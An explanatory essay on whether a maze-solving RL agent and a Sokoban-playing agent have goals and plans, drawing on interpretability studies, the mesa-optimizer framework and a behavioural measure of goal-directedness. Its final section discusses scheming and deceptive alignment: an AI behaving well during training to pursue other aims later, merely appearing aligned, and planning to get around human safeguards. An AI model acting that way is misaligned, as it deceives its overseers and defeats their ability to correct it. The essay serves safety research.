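An agent's next move depends on where it is heading and on how it works out the way there. Suppose, to simplify, that a network picks a destination d from the picture x and then uses both to choose its move a:

d = g(x)  
a = r(x, d)

A planner represents later moves on the way to d, so planning concerns r. The network's goal depends on g, which determines what the network heads for and whether that is what its designers intended. A real network may not separate these parts so clearly, and one that follows cues may have no separate d. But the distinction explains why finding a misplaced goal in one agent is consistent with finding a plan in the other.

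Mini and colleagues changed something close to d. When their edits worked, the mouse headed for a new place and found its own way there. The edits to the Sokoban agent changed intermediate results of r, so a box took a different route to a target that was already on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to editing a destination when they used a probe for the target that the agent would fill next. Those edits rarely worked, and a success would only have changed the order in which the agent filled four targets that it had to fill anyway. The experiments therefore show that the Sokoban agent plans, but they don't test whether it has a goal. The maze agent's target can be moved, although no one has shown that the agent plans how to reach it.

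The Sokoban agent's behaviour shows some signs of a goal. When researchers stop forcing it onto a poor route, it usually works out a better one, so it adapts to reach some outcome. We don't know exactly which outcome, because every training level had four boxes and four targets, and putting every box on a target also meant covering every target. A level with four boxes and five targets would distinguish these two goals. An agent that aimed to put every box on a target could stop after the fourth box, while one that aimed to cover every target might keep moving boxes.

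### Is either agent a mesa-optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what training optimizes a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is the one that training uses, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return.

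This definition is about internal structure, so good play alone can't show that an agent meets it. For the maze agent, there is little other evidence. Its channels mark a place, but researchers haven't found that it represents alternative routes or scores them.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When it later meets blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the red objects. They call a mesa-optimizer like this *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective agrees with the base objective only on the training data. The maze agent fails in almost the same way, but unless it turns out to search, it is neither pseudo-aligned nor a mesa-optimizer in their sense, and has only a behavioural objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like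 a brick. A behavioural objective is informative only if it is simpler than a list of what the system does. "Cheese when it is near, otherwise the upper right" meets this condition for the maze agent, though it doesn't cover the runs that end in neither place.

The Sokoban agent comes closer to the definition. It extends several path segments and selects among them, which counts as search under the looser definitions, at least for the route of a single box. Its objective is harder to find. The network's critic is trained to estimate the return, but the action probabilities come from a separate output and don't depend on that estimate. The network instead selects between routes by the strength of the activation along them. In the experiment with routes of 7 and 13 pushes, this strength favoured the longer route even though it would have earned less. If path strength counts as the mesa-objective,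 the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer whose objective is a rough substitute for the reward. Nobody has found an objective in the network that scores whole solutions, if the definition requires one.

Taufeeque and colleagues use the term more loosely, for AIs that have learned to pursue goals "through internal reasoning". The Sokoban agent fits that description more easily, if we grant that it has a goal.

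The stricter definition matters to Hubinger and colleagues because they worry about systems that optimize for something coherent and unsafe. They assume that a system that searches has enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Search may not be necessary, since the maze agent has no known search and can still competently go to the wrong place, though this example would no longer count if someone found search in it. Search may not be sufficient either, because the Sokoban agent's known competition is between directions at single squares, and that could work well without any objective for the level as a whole.

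### Several goals, or one still to be found

Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze agent's goals are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", and that many policy networks may be best understood as pursuing several goals, with context determining which is active. Turner, who supervised the project, calls these context-activated motivations *shards*. The training levels give this view some support. Because the cheese was placed within a 5×5 region, going to the corner would not have earned the full reward. The network didn't learn to go only to the cheese either, so it must have learned some mixture of the two. But that mixture could be a set of cues rather than a set of goals.

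Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of both studies that probed the Sokoban agent, described a different research programme in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He wants to study small networks with long-term "wants" to find out how a network represents a want and turns it into action. He would then look for the same mechanisms in larger networks, up to the most capable language models. He offered the Sokoban agent as a "model organism", a simple system that researchers study to learn about more complicated ones. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise hope that identifying a model's goal directly would let people monitor it and correct goal misgeneralization.

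Garriga-Alonso took the agent's use of thinking time as evidence that it "really has this goal" inside. He argued that training had selected strongly for solving levels, and that levels are solved by planning. This is a good argument that the agent plans, but a weaker one that it has the goal of solving levels. Training in the original maze experiment selected just as consistently for reaching the cheese, and the mouse learned to go to the corner instead.

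He also thought Turner's view "more right than wrong". He expected trained networks to contain other mechanisms besides their main goal, such as a bias towards going right, and thought researchers might find some in the Sokoban agent. One small example is that the agent's slightly uneven weights favour *down* over *right* when two routes are equally good. This affects only which route it takes to the same destination.

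His original idea for detecting plans was that a planner has to imagine several futures, rate each one and pick the best. Researchers might never understand how a network imagines the futures or why it prefers some of them, but its activations should contain a set of numbers, the highest of which determines the action. Researchers could catalogue thousands of these sets, use them to tell when the network expects a large reward, or set the numbers to zero to prevent it from pursuing long-term goals.

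Filan objected that picking the highest number doesn't show how far ahead the goal lies, since a person could rate actions by whether they involve waving the left arm. Garriga-Alonso answered that a network would probably store short-term goals more efficiently as ready-made skills, without comparing outcomes each time. The Sokoban results are a bigger problem for Garriga-Alonso's idea. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one, and a later analysis of the weights traced the choice of route to many small competitions between directions. The kind of detector Garriga-Alonso had in mind might pick up those competitions, but they wouldn't reveal the agent's goal in the level.

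### What if the planner is made of local rules?

A sceptic could say that both agents are just collections of learned local rules. The Sokoban agent's kernels are small, and each one only passes activation to a neighbouring square or suppresses a competing direction. The sceptic might object that a definition of planning broad enough to include this would include almost anything.

Standard planning methods also consist of local rules, which weakens this objection. Value iteration, the method built into the VIN, updates each square using only its neighbours, but it finds the best route across the whole board if repeated often enough. Small parts can together represent later moves and act on them, as the Sokoban agent's kernels do when they extend its record of future pushes.

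The sceptic has a stronger case about goals. In value iteration, the goal is represented by the reward R assigned to each square. Moving a large reward from one square to another changes the best route from nearly every square. To show that the Sokoban agent has a goal in this sense, researchers would have to find activations that play the same role as R. The obvious candidates are the positive values that start a path at each target. Researchers could suppress these at a real target and write them onto an empty square, repeating the edit at every tick because the network keeps receiving the original picture. If the agent then pushed a box to the false target by a sensible route, it would have both a plan and a movable goal.

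The edits to the maze agent's channel 55 already come close to this experiment. But the reply about planning doesn't work for this agent, because nobody has found a record in its network of the moves it will make later. The sceptic can still say that the agent combines a marker for cheese with a set of rules about walls.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

One can also try to measure goal-directedness without looking inside at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the extent to which "it is pursuing U" predicts an agent's actions better than chance, where U is a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. When the agent sees the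 full state of the game, the measure is

MEG(π, U) = max_β E[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, E is the average over what the agent does, and |A| is the number of available actions. The policy π_β is that of an imaginary agent that pursues U with a competence set by β. At β = 0 this imaginary agent acts at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more reliably. Because β is fitted, an agent can count as having a goal even if it pursues that goal imperfectly.

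In the simplest example, a mouse chooses between two places, one of which has cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same, and the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between the two places at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

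To apply this to the maze agent, researchers would need to run the agent freely in the game, which is easy, and calculate π_β for each maze, which takes little compute because a maze has at most 625 squares. They would also have to choose which utility functions to try and which mazes to average over, and those choices would largely determine the answer.

As a rough illustration, we can treat each of the 5,239 mazes with a fork as a single choice between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so its MEG would be about 0.09 for the cheese and exactly the same for the corner. The two are equal because MEG scores pursuing something the same as avoiding it, and in a choice between two places, avoiding one means pursuing the other. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance could fix this. Scoring every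 step would add little information about which goal the mouse has, because the moves before the fork lead towards both places.

A utility function that assigned value to both the cheese and the corner would probably predict the mouse's moves better. It could also help to separate goals from cues. If straight-line distance to the cheese still improved the predictions after researchers had fitted the best values for the two places, that would favour cues. Accurate predictions alone wouldn't favour either explanation, because a mouse with the rule "go up and right" makes many of the same moves as one trying to reach the corner.

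The choice of mazes matters because MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations tested. If the cheese is always in the corner, the two goals predict the same moves and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that changing the environment might distinguish true goals from ones that coincide with them. They also think methods based on a network's internals might eventually do better than behavioural ones.

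Calculating MEG would take far more computation for the Sokoban agent, because the exact method would have to repeatedly compute a value for every possible arrangement of the player and boxes. The agent would presumably score well for the goal of solving levels, but on the standard levels it would score equally well for the goal of covering every target and the goal of putting every box on a target. Some of its behaviour would also provide no evidence about its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues report that when the agent has made a level unsolvable, it goes in circles until time runs out. No move can then affect whether it finishes the level, so its MEG for finishing is zero from that point on, whatever its goal was.

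### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that particular cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still go if it could only eat the cheese later. They also imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. In their view, a goal depends partly on the world outside the agent, so researchers may not find all of it inside the agent.

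Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the yellow gem and the red line is close to the last of these cases and suggests a partial answer. Before the test, "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" described the agent equally well. Afterwards, the first was a much better description. Some pairs of goals will predict the same behavior in every test anyone runs, but in a small game researchers can keep designing tests to distinguish the ones they care about.

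Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue from this that networks don't encode goals directly and that many different weight settings can serve the same goal. The result is a good reason not to expect channel 55 to mean the same thing in another maze network. It has little bearing on what channel 55 does in this network, because Mini and colleagues read activations while the network was running and moved the network's target by changing those activations.

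### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine tests of behaviour with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one test, they rotated and reflected the grids and swapped the start with the goal, which changes how the task looks but not how hard it is, and found no significant change in performance. The maze agent would probably fail this test, because it tends to move up and to the right whichever way the maze is turned.

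The language model pursued its stated goal less reliably when the grid contained something that looked like a goal. When there was a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect this comes from the usual role of keys in games. If so, an association from training competes with the stated goal, much as the corner competes with the cheese in the maze solver.

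Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. The distinction is useful, but the percentage probably overstates how many mistakes the inaccurate picture explains. In open parts of a grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so many mistakes would look correct by chance even on a wrong map.

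The evidence for a plan is much weaker than in Sokoban. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe predicted its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The activations therefore contain some information about the route, but not much that the probe could read. Copying activations from altered grids changed the model's choices only when the researchers copied them at every layer at once. By Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, the model hasn't been shown to have a causally represented plan, though it reaches the goal in many grids.

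*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a protocol called FIT-Eval that rates a system's purpose and foresight on separate scales. The lowest level of the purpose scale is for systems that have no goal representation and are "purely reactive". The maze agent shows that a system can be reactive in the literal sense and still have a goal representation. It computes every move from the current picture alone, yet it contains a marker that researchers can move to send it somewhere else.

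### From grid games to scheming

Much of the interest in the two agents comes from a worry about far more capable systems. Garriga-Alonso uses *scheming* for an AI that has internalised some goal and pursues it through actions people would not approve of if they knew about them or the reason for them. Hubinger and colleagues describe a particularly concerning form, *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the base objective but pursues it only as a means to an end, behaving well during training so that it can pursue something else later.

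Protecting a goal from changes in training takes more than the ability to plan. The system needs some model of the training process, so that it can represent that its present behaviour affects how training will change it. It also needs a goal that extends past the current episode, because otherwise it would gain nothing by protecting the goal.

Neither agent had any way to acquire these. Each receives only a picture of the current game, which shows nothing about its weights or the people training it. The maze agent has no memory, and the Sokoban agent's memory is blank at the start of each level. Their returns count only rewards from the current episode, and they have no action that would let them prepare for the next one. Their failure to scheme therefore gives no reason to think that language models, which can read about how they are trained, won't scheme. The Sokoban agent's plan and the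 maze agent's misplaced goal also don't make scheming more likely in those models, since neither supplies the missing ingredients.

The maze agent did what its designers wanted in training and something else afterwards, as a schemer would, but for a different reason. It reached the cheese in training because the rules or goals it had learned led it there in those mazes. If researchers gave it the same mazes today, it would behave the same way whether or not they were updating its weights.

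Suppose the maze had a lamp that was lit only during training, and the mouse went to the cheese when the lamp was on and to the corner when it was off. This wouldn't be enough to show scheming, since the mouse might have learned to associate the lamp with cheese. Researchers would have to show that it went to the cheese in order to keep training from removing its preference for the corner.

In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested another possible link. Stories about dangerous AI often involve a system that acquires resources, and the Sokoban agent's pacing is a small example of this because it gains the agent time to think. Garriga-Alonso thought this was a good point. The comparison partly fits, because the agent gives up some reward to gain computation that helps it finish the level. But training rewarded pacing within single levels, and the extra computation is useless after the level ends.

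Garriga-Alonso had become less sure of his approach by the time of the interview. He had wanted to understand planning because he thought scheming required careful prediction of many possible futures, but he now thought it might be much more reactive. An AI that wants to do something needs only a short chain of reasoning to see that it can't do it unless it appears aligned. It could then do whatever seems aligned at each moment, and a detector that looks for elaborate comparisons of futures might miss it.

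Filan replied that an AI that plays along during training may not need to think much, but one that tries to get around human safeguards after deployment might need to plan a great deal. Garriga-Alonso agreed that this could be true if the safeguards were complicated enough. He concluded that his first idea of what planning would look like was probably wrong, but that planning was still worth studying.
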